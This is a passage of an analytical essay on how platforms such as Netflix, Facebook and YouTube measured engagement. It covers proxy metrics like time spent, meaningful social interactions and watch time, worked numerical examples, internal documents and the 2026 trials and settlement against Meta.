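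The comparison with traps works well as an account of the mechanism. It shows how a system can hold many people without any engineer deciding to hold a particular person. It also helps explain Willow's treatment of newcomers. The system needs data to make recommendations that keep people listening, and a listener who leaves in the first week provides little. Seaver writes that "an infrastructure is a trap in slow motion", extending the idea to services where the recommender chooses nearly everything on the screen.

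The comparison is less convincing about intent. A hunter means to harm the animal, and Seaver concedes that this was "not what people meant" when they spoke of capturing users. He told Reimagining the Internet that the people who built these systems had mostly thought of them as "neat". Listeners can also switch off, and a radio station that played good music would keep its audience too. High retention fits both a trap and a service people love, so captivation metrics can't show which one a company has built. Seaver says that traps can be productive and that capture isn't always wicked, but then calling a system a trap no longer tells us whether its users are worse off.

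### When behaviour misleads a well-meaning platform

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform run only to make its users happy. It can still fail, because it has to infer what people want from what they do. Economists call this inference revealed preference, and it is valid only if people choose what they want. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A kind host may conclude that the guest would like more, when the guest is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

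In their model, a reflective part of the user decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive part can keep the session going. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective part, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *W*. After each item, the reflective part still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and still cost *W*, but the impulsive part carries on after each item with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. The expected results are:

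Benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away.

Ana, an invented user, watches short videos after dinner. With *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, she wants five videos on average and gains one unit from each. The platform then tries different kinds of video.

| Videos | *p* | *q* | Session length | Benefit to Ana |
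|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Most tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Ana watches an average of eight videos per session whether the platform makes its videos more tempting or more interesting. She is glad to have watched all eight of the more interesting videos, but would rather have skipped three of the more tempting ones. The platform therefore can't tell from session length whether it has helped her. If it keeps making the videos more tempting, her sessions get longer until she abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

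The example also applies to Netflix's argument about cancellation. Ana's reflective side decides whether she comes back, so her return is a better sign of the service's value to her than the minutes she spends on it. But she returns whether a session is worth eight units to her or one, so retention shows that she considers the service better than nothing but gives little evidence of how much better. An AI lab that trains a model on whether users keep chatting must likewise infer value from continued use.

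Long sessions can be misleading because people stay longer both when they are tempted and when, as with the recipe app, they can't find what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A company's success with engagement metrics for one kind of content is therefore weak evidence that they will work for another.

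The model assumes that the reflective self is right, but some people may enjoy the extra hour and merely feel that they ought to regret it. The model also doesn't estimate how many real sessions resemble Ana's. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, especially where people make many choices quickly. If so, her case would be common on social feeds and rarer when someone picks a film for the evening.

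### The engineers' reply

Engineers answer that ratings mislead too, and that behaviour shows more accurately what people want to watch. Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice-president of product, imagined a viewer who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but watches Sandler ten times as often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," he said (Tubefilter, 2017). Netflix's engineers had made the same point in an earlier interview with *Wired*, which Gizmodo quoted. They called many ratings "aspirational" and said that people who rate *Schindler's List* highly may not want to watch it on a Wednesday night after work.

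Behaviour is also far more plentiful than ratings, because every play, skip and pause leaves a record, whereas a rating takes effort. In 2017 Netflix replaced its stars with thumbs up and down, after tests in which thumbs drew 200% more ratings. It now showed a percentage match beside each title, which it said was based on each member's viewing habits and behaviour. Seaver found that the music companies were similarly confident in their records of what listeners did. Around 2014 their user researchers mostly worked on questions such as where to put the buttons, while engineers used the data to infer what listeners were like.

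People do describe themselves flatteringly. But a viewer who praises the documentary and watches the comedy may be showing off, or may really want to see the documentary and keep putting it off, and the viewing record is the same either way. More data doesn't help, because even with a billion sessions like Ana's, the platform could estimate session length very precisely and still not know whether she was glad of the time.

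*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) partly supports the engineers. It compared the interests that 698 users of a news recommender had stated with the articles they clicked. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, compared with the 55% to 62% expected by chance. Much of what else they read fell outside those interests, so a company that relied on stated interests alone would serve its readers poorly. The comparison can't show that clicks were a better guide to what readers wanted, because it uses clicks as the standard.

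Some researchers therefore try to combine stated preferences with engagement data. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people according to those people's stated values. The results suggested that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking by engagement. But according to *Compass* (2026), users who build a feed entirely from stated preferences have to put in a lot of work and lose the personalisation that engagement data provides.

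## Facebook: active users, time spent and meaningful interactions

Facebook's managers first aimed to increase the number of people using the site, then added goals for how much time they spent there, and in 2018 switched to a weighted count of comments, reactions and shares. Outsiders know an unusual amount about these changes from leaked documents and the exhibits that lawyers showed juries in 2026.

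### Monthly users and the growth team

In 2007 social networks often announced how many people had registered, a number that rarely fell because it included people who had stopped using the site. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, chose monthly active users instead. Alex Schultz, an early member of the company's growth team, told a Stanford class in 2014 that Zuckerberg published this number and held everyone inside the company to it. It was a better measure of use than registrations because it excluded people within a month of their last visit.

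Chamath Palihapitiya, who joined Facebook in 2007, led the growth team. The team could change the product, including the sign-up pages, emails and friend suggestions, whereas a marketing department would have bought advertisements.

Facebook looked for an activation rule, something newcomers do early on that separates those who stay from those who leave. In a talk some years later, Palihapitiya gave the rule as seven friends in ten days. Other accounts from the company make it ten friends in 14 days. The difference probably doesn't matter much, because a newcomer's chances of staying are unlikely to jump at exactly the seventh friend. The rule was useful mainly because it gave many teams the same simple goal.

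A goal of getting newcomers to seven friends can mislead a team about why people stay. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 newcomers reach seven friends, and 300 of those (75%) are still active three months later, compared with 120 of the other 600 (20%). The team then improves its friend suggestions, and another 100 people reach seven friends. If having more friends causes people to stay, about 55 more of them should stay. But if sociable people tend both to add friends and to stay, perhaps no more will, because the extra 100 have only added colleagues they barely know. An A/B test could distinguish between these explanations, but the team meets its goal in either case.

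In a June 2016 memo, Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that connecting people justified all the company's growth work, including its "questionable contact importing practices", even if terrorists used its tools to coordinate an attack. After BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke a debate and hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it. Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. The memo is good evidence of what a senior executive could say to colleagues, but much weaker evidence of company policy.

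### How the ratio of daily to monthly users spread

In May 2007 Facebook let outside developers build games and other apps that ran inside its site. Invitations from friends could bring an app millions of users in weeks, many of whom never opened it again, so the number of installations was a poor measure of whether people liked it. Chen first came across the DAU/MAU ratio in this period, when people used it to evaluate Facebook apps. He writes that investors and others came to judge other consumer apps by the ratio too because Facebook talked about it.

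The underlying counts then moved into the documents that companies write for investors. Zynga, which made the Facebook game *FarmVille*, reported daily and monthly users when it filed to sell shares in 2011. Facebook's own filing followed in February 2012:

| | December 2010 | December 2011 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 608 million | 845 million | 39% |
| Daily active users | 327 million | 483 million | 48% |
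| Daily as a share of monthly | 54% | 57% | |

Few companies could match the ratio in the last row. Chen found that it was already very high in a Facebook media kit from 2004, when the site had about 70,000 users. Facebook had therefore popularised a measure on which it had always scored well, and companies with different products had to explain why their ratios were lower.

Chen also says he has never seen a product go from 10% to 40% through sheer effort, because each kind of product seems to have its own natural rhythm. If he is right, the ratio is more useful as a description of a product than as a target for its team. He still thinks it should be the "guiding light" for a product that people use often and keep using, and that makes its money from advertising. Facebook was such a product, and advertising provided 85% of its revenue in 2011.

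### Time as a goal

Once a company has most of a country's internet users, it can't add many more there, but it can try to keep them on its service longer, which leaves room for more advertisements. In April 2016 Zuckerberg told investors that people spent an average of more than 50 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Time spent was already a target inside the company. In a 2015 email, which was part of the evidence against Meta in 2026, he sought a 12% increase.

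In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we focused on time spent as one of the major engagement goals" and said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. Lee (2026) reports in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* that Zuckerberg conceded setting goals to increase the time teenagers spent on the platform.

In February 2026 Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a lawsuit against Meta and YouTube by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said their products had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, reminded him that he had told Congress he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. Lanier then showed the jury internal documents with "milestones" for daily use of Instagram that rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg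 defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026).

Zuckerberg answered that time was a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable. He assumed that people do more of something if it is useful to them, and said this was different from asking a team to make users spend a certain amount of time. Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that some of the documents appeared to contradict what he had told Congress. He replied that the company used to have goals for time spent but had deliberately moved away from them.

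The milestones amount to a rise of 15% in three years, or a little under 5% a year. They could be a forecast, which any company that sells advertising needs to plan its revenue, or they could be targets under another name. The numbers would look the same either way, so deciding between the two requires knowing whether anyone's bonus, or any team's permission to launch a feature, depended on reaching them. "Milestone" is a strange word for a mere forecast, but the word alone isn't enough to show that Zuckerberg misled Congress.

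Lanier also asked whether people might do something more because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said that could be true but that he didn't think it applied here. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of this problem, a user's sessions get longer when the videos are more interesting, but also when they are only harder to stop watching. Calling time a proxy for value assumes that sessions are longer because the videos are more interesting.

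Meta's better argument is commercial. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, Zuckerberg said that people who have bad experiences will stop using the product, so the company gains nothing by maximising their attention. He also testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. His point about bad experiences holds when they are bad enough to drive people away, but someone can dislike an hour on Instagram and still come back the next day because their friends are there.

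The revenue figure is also weak reassurance, because a teenager may stay for decades. According to a 2018 internal document, to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". According to another, from 2020, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook, although the minimum age is 13. Lanier also produced documents about raising the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. Zuckerberg said he couldn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old, which is partly fair, since lawyers had picked these sentences out of a huge number of documents.

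### The verdicts and the settlement with the states

Meta lost both trials. On 24 March 2026 the New Mexico jury found that it had misled people about the safety of its apps and had put young users at risk, and set the penalty at $375 million (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August a judge there ordered it to pay a further $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026).

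A day after the New Mexico verdict, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed Kaley and awarded her $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, leaving its arguments for later filings (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

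A third trial, in a case brought by a group of states, opened in Oakland on 18 August. On 25 August the states' lawyers showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide about government regulation that read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The director didn't remember writing it. Meta settled the next morning, before Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had finished testifying. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that the judge entered the consent judgment later that day, making the terms binding.

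Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion in a settlement, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Some of the terms limit the same quantities that Facebook's teams once tried to raise. Users aged 13 to 17 get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. The apps also lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. and send them no notifications during school hours. Teenagers must be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. A parent can lift the daily limit and the night-time block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

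If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, Meta pays the higher sum and the daily limit falls to one hour, according to both attorneys general. The Daily Journal instead reports that the limit falls to an hour after five years whether or not they do. Meta's chief legal officer said that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us". A company that limits teenagers' time on its own may send them to a rival's app, so Meta has some reason to want the tighter rules, even though they would cost it more.

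Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement doesn't end the claims of individuals and school districts (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The next federal test case is due in February 2027.

The exhibits are better evidence about Meta's metrics than these outcomes are. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies were liable for harm to one woman, and the New Mexico jury had to decide whether Meta had misled the public and endangered children. Neither jury had to decide whether time spent was still a goal after 2017. The states settled before their jury reached a verdict.

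### Points for comments and reactions

The best-known of the "other metrics" that followed time spent is meaningful social interactions, which Facebook's staff called MSI. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful interactions with each other. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable to them. He cited research suggesting that talking with friends is better for people than passively watching videos.

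In September 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* described how Facebook measured meaningful interactions, using documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment or a share with text was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

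Here is how two invented posts would score before that last step, a photograph from someone's holiday and a complaint about a neighbour's parking:

| Action | Points each | Holiday photo | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Share without text | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total points** | | **140** | **340** |

The photo gets 66 responses and the complaint only 36, yet the complaint scores more than twice as much. Eight long comments account for most of the difference. Together they add 240 points, whether the neighbours are offering to help or insulting each other.

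Ranking software has to choose posts before anyone has responded to them, so it works with predictions. If *p*ᵢ is the predicted chance that a particular user will respond in way *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that response, then the post's score for that user is

Score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

If a long comment has a weight of 30 and a like has a weight of 1, a 2% chance of a long comment adds 0.6 to a post's score, as much as a 60% chance of a like. Someone has to choose these weights, and this is a form of commensuration because it sets how many likes a comment is worth. The software then applies the weights to billions of posts.

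According to Hagey and Horwitz, a team of Facebook data scientists soon wrote that the approach was having unhealthy side effects on important kinds of public content, such as politics and news. Another internal memo found misinformation and violent material to be far too common among reshared posts. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. European political parties told Facebook that they had become more negative because attacks now did better. Petre found this kind of reactivity at Gawker, but here it affected what parties said to voters.

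Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Some employees warned early on that this might favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news.

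In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions in its feed ranking to four times that of a like, and in 2020 it cut it to one and a half times. In September 2020 it reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall, which makes it harder to understand why the change took three years.

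Anger can still raise a post's ranking when the angry reaction has a weight of zero, because angry people also write long comments. If all 12 reactions to the parking complaint are angry, the complaint loses 60 points but still beats the photo by 280 to 140. To deal with that, Facebook had to change how it treated comments and shares. In spring 2020, when ranking posts about politics and health, it stopped boosting those that long chains of people were likely to reshare. In August 2021 it said it would rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

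Meta told the *Journal* that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisanship in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but Facebook's researchers made a weaker claim in the documents, which was that the formula rewarded divisive posts. The company also said that any optimisation will have some bad effects, and that it employs teams to find and reduce them. The repeated changes to the weights at least partly support this.

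### An experiment with Twitter's feed

Internal documents can't easily show whether users wanted the angrier posts. Users may follow angry people on purpose, in which case the software is only giving them more of what they asked for. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025). Twitter suited the question because it offered two feeds. One ranked tweets by predicted engagement, using ten kinds of behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The other showed the latest tweets from accounts the user followed.

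The study ran for just over two weeks in February 2023, with 806 American users. A browser extension hid each person's ranked feed while it copied the first ten tweets. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. For each of these roughly twenty tweets, shown in random order, participants then said what they thought the writer was feeling, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

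The table gives the difference that ranking made, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the newest-first feed:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the other feed about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Readers would prefer the ranked tweet about 52% of the time, but only about 45% of the time if both tweets were political.

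The political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Both feeds reflect the accounts people chose to follow, so that choice can't explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues found that ranking made readers feel a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected those three negative emotions to decrease, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and people should return to what cheers them up. The result casts some doubt on Zuckerberg's argument that people leave when they have bad experiences, although the study didn't follow anyone long enough to see who left.

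Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A manager who looked only at time spent would therefore have kept it, and could not have known that readers liked its political tweets less than the ones they would otherwise have seen. Overall, however, users did slightly prefer the ranked feed. Ranking by engagement seems to have worked reasonably well for most subjects and badly for politics, where people often respond to things they would rather not have read.

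The researchers also built a third feed for each person, using the ten tweets that person most wanted to see from roughly the same set. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. People who choose their own political reading may therefore hear less from those they disagree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and this problem went away.

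This third feed was an exploratory addition to the planned study and drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall. The effects on how people feel about their opponents may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the feed algorithm had no significant effect on polarisation, even over three months. But that experiment couldn't detect whether ranking had changed what people post, which was the European parties' complaint.

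### Whether the objective changed

The move to meaningful interactions changed what Facebook's software was designed to increase. The company accepted a drop in time spent, which was therefore not its only goal. In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. With about 1.4 billion daily users, that is around two minutes each.

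Facebook's reasons for accepting the loss are less clear. Zuckerberg said it was for users' well-being. The documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe also give a commercial reason. During 2017 people had been commenting and posting less, though they weren't spending less time on Facebook, and staff feared that they would eventually stop using it. Both reasons could be sincere, and nobody had to choose between them as long as both supported the same changes.

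In April 2020, Zuckerberg considered a staff proposal to extend that spring's change for political and health posts to other subjects, so that Facebook would stop boosting posts merely because long chains of people were likely to reshare them. According to one employee's notes of the meeting, he was unwilling to do this if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions (MSI), the metric Facebook had introduced to represent the quality of people's interactions. This is only one decision, but it put the metric ahead of improving what people saw.

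There is some evidence on the other side. From 2019 Facebook asked some users whether particular posts had been worth their time, and used the answers to predict which other posts people would find worthwhile. This signal differs from a comment or a click because it relies on what people say they value. Only the company knows how much weight it carried relative to the 30 points for a comment.

Meta continued to present longer use as a sign of success. In July 2025, eight years after the company had supposedly stopped setting goals for time spent, Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had raised it by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a single quarter. Meta may have had no such goals, but a team without a target for time spent can still know that its chief executive will announce any increase to investors. The company has since brought engagement into the training of its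 AI characters as well.

The 2018 change replaced one count of behaviour with another, probably somewhat better one, but the company still judged itself by how much people used its products. The limit on teenagers' use differs from any of the metrics Facebook chose for itself because, once a 15-year-old has had two hours, a more tempting feed can't add more time unless a parent allows it.

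## YouTube: watch time and the goal of a billion hours a day

In 2012 YouTube gave up about a fifth of its views in the hope of getting more viewing time. Facebook made a different trade in 2018, when it accepted less viewing time in the hope of getting more comments. Most of the YouTube story comes from Cristos Goodrow, the engineer responsible for YouTube's search and recommendations, who has reason to defend the change. He has explained it to reporters, to readers of a business book and, in 2026, to a jury.

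### Why YouTube stopped maximising views

Goodrow joined YouTube in February 2011. That year the company launched a machine-learning system built to maximise the number of videos people started. Views went up a lot, and the team was delighted until it looked at individual sessions. Goodrow described one to Tandon, a journalist at *Businessworld*. A viewer searching for a boxing match clicked on four videos whose thumbnails promised the fight, but each showed someone talking about it. He found the match itself on the fifth click. The system recorded five views where a good search result would have produced one, so it counted the misleading videos as successes.

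Goodrow wanted to count time instead. His September 2011 email to YouTube's leaders, quoted in *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, began, "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time". He argued that because people value their time, those who spend more of it on YouTube must be getting more value from the site. Watch time is a good measure of value for the boxing fan, since someone who leaves after thirty seconds has probably been misled and someone who stays to the final bell has probably found the fight. It is less reliable late at night, when a viewer may watch a third hour of videos only because stopping is hard.

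YouTube changed its suggested videos on 15 March 2012, and views fell by about 20% in a day. "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). He swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that they were watching for longer. Some executives and video creators objected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*. Creators received a share of the advertising income, so fewer views meant less money. One told Goodrow he would have to go back to work because he could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow felt bad but says the man had been making misleading videos. People who made short, honest videos may have lost views too, though Goodrow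 doesn't mention them.

In a blog post that August, YouTube mocked the old system with the question "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and said that it would also bring creators more revenue. YouTube wrote that some creators had already shortened their videos, hoping that more viewers would reach the end, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. It told both groups that changing the length wouldn't help, because YouTube ranked videos by how much they added to the whole viewing session, including what the person watched next. In October YouTube began to rank its search results by watch time too.

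YouTube said that total viewing time rose immediately. When views fall by 20%, the average view has to become 25% longer to keep the total level. Outside figures from 2012 are mixed. Softpedia reported that the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, a rise of only 17%, and that total time on the site had fallen. But an analyst cited in VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* noted that time per viewer had increased over the previous year. Any early fall didn't last, since by 2015 YouTube was reporting that watch time was growing by at least 50% a year.

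### Three videos about a dripping tap

Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap and YouTube has three videos to rank. One shows the repair clearly in two minutes. Another takes fifteen minutes, most of them about the presenter's kitchen. The third has a thumbnail of a flooded house and never gets to the repair. The viewing time that YouTube can expect from suggesting a video is the chance of a click multiplied by the average minutes watched after a click:

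| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes per click | Expected minutes | Rank by clicks | Rank by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded house | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 | 3 |
| Short and useful | 20% | 1.8 | 0.36 | 2 | 2 |
| Long and mediocre | 12% | 6 | 0.72 | 3 | 1 |

Ranking by minutes watched moves the flooded-house video from first place to last, as YouTube intended. It also puts the mediocre video above the useful one, which has a 20% chance of a click and would need 40% to tie. Counting the rest of the session could make this worse, because a viewer who has learned how to fix the tap may stop watching to do it.

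YouTube's engineers later made the system better at recognising "single-use videos", often how-to videos, because someone who watches a video about fixing a pipe isn't necessarily interested in plumbing. This helps with later recommendations, but a two-minute video still adds no more than two minutes of watch time per view.

### Objectives and key results

YouTube pursued watch time through objectives and key results (OKRs), a goal-setting method that Andy Grove developed at the chipmaker Intel. The investor John Doerr brought it to Google and later wrote a book about it, *Measure What Matters*, in which Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, tell the story of the billion-hour goal. According to Penguin Random House's page for the book, an objective is what an organisation wants to achieve, and key results are the specific, measurable steps towards it within a set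 time. Everyone in the organisation can see everyone else's goals, including the chief executive's.

Many OKRs state an aim followed by "as measured by" and some numbers. A summary of the book, *'Measure What Matters' by John Doerr* (2019), gives the example of a company aiming to become the leading photo-hosting website, as measured by reaching 100 million users and 1 billion uploads by the end of the year. At Google, employees score themselves from 0 to 1 on each goal, and 0.7 or more means great progress or complete success. The method usefully makes a team say exactly what it will count, but it also builds a proxy into every goal, so a photo site could reach both numbers while losing people's pictures.

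When Goodrow arrived, YouTube had about 800 employees, who wrote hundreds of OKRs every quarter. A team of ten might list thirty or forty and finish fewer than half. A single company-wide number was an obvious remedy, because each team could use it to decide which goals to drop.

The method's advocates recommend keeping these goals separate from pay so that people dare to aim high, according to the notes in *Measure What Matters by John Doerr*. YouTube doesn't seem to have done so. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that the company used its main metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff.

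### Ten times as many hours

In the autumn of 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his deputies set a goal of increasing viewing tenfold, to a billion hours a day, by the end of 2016. According to The Information, that was about 20% of all the time people spent watching television, a comparison YouTube used to put the number in context. The comparison indicates how much viewing YouTube might win from broadcasters, but not how many hours of YouTube people would be glad to have watched.

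In Doerr's book, Goodrow describes a four-year goal that the company broke down into annual objectives and quarterly key results. To grow tenfold in four years, watch time had to rise by an average of 78% a year. Optimistic forecasts at the time had it reaching 400 million hours, which from the same starting point required only 41% a year. Steady growth from 100 million hours a day at the end of 2012 would have meant 178 million a year later, then 316 million, 562 million and finally a billion. (The starting figure is approximate, because YouTube's August 2012 post mentioned 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day.)

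The company stayed close to this path. MediaPost notes that YouTube was a third of the way to a billion hours a day in 2014, the year Wojcicki took over, and by mid-2015 the total had passed 500 million, according to Business Insider's source. For the final stretch in 2016, staff made about 150 small changes that each raised watch time by around 0.2%, according to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, which summarizes Doerr's book. If their effects compounded without overlapping, the changes added 35%, enough to raise daily watch time from 740 million hours to a billion. YouTube reached the goal in October, two months early.

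Employees learned that the goal outranked other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision. Doerr told a podcast from ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that the aim was "not revenues, not ads". The goal could still help revenue, because YouTube can show more advertisements to people who watch for longer. But The Information's article was about revenue falling short of forecasts, so putting hours first may have reduced revenue for a while.

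Staff could give up some watch time for another purpose, but only after calculating the loss and deciding it was worth it. In 2015, for example, YouTube began to demote sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages. None of these accounts describes a similar requirement that teams trying to raise watch time first estimate how many viewers would regret the extra viewing.

Goodrow had earlier presented hours as only a better estimate of value than views. But when he announced the result in February 2017, in *You know what's cool?*, he wrote that the milestone "represents the enjoyment" of YouTube's videos. He pictured people spending a billion hours a day "rewarding their curiosity" and discovering great music. This looks like surrogation, though a company blog post celebrating a target is unlikely to express doubts about it.

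### Surveys and quality watch time

YouTube says it changed its recommendation system in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, not just watch time, and judged satisfaction by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Arab News reported that, according to Goodrow and his colleague Jim McFadden, a later update promoted the videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. They wanted to keep people from feeling bad after hours of uninspired viewing.

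Goodrow explained the method on the YouTube blog in September 2021. "Not all watchtime is equal," he wrote, and admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so the company trains a model on the answers it has to predict everyone else's. It checks the predictions against some answers it kept out of the training.

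Netflix dropped its star ratings in 2017 because people rated the films they admired above the ones they watched. YouTube uses star ratings to correct for the opposite problem, that people watch videos they have a low opinion of.

For the dripping tap, suppose that viewers give high ratings to 90% of the time they spend on the useful video but only 30% of the time on the mediocre one. The useful video then averages 0.32 valued minutes per suggestion (0.36 × 0.9) and the mediocre one 0.22 (0.72 × 0.3), so the useful video ranks first again. But if the mediocre video's share is 50%, it averages 0.36 and stays ahead. Length still counts for a lot, because the survey only affects which minutes are included.

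In April 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two more internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. YouTube hadn't decided how to calculate quality watch time, but the metric already influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators. The company declined to comment on either metric or to say whether it had stopped using the old one.

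Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that viewer feedback couldn't serve this purpose, because people who like extreme videos rate them highly. She pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also dislike a video for reasons unrelated to its quality. Large numbers of them disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest the company's treatment of creators.

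YouTube now describes viewer satisfaction as its main aim, subject to limits. Goodrow told Tubefilter in 2021 that satisfaction was the most important thing for the recommendation system "after responsibility". When asked whether watching half of a five-minute video was better than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one, he said it depended on which the viewer found more satisfying. He has also said that the system follows no fixed formula and weighs each signal differently for different people. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much watch time still counts.

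### YouTube's goals in court

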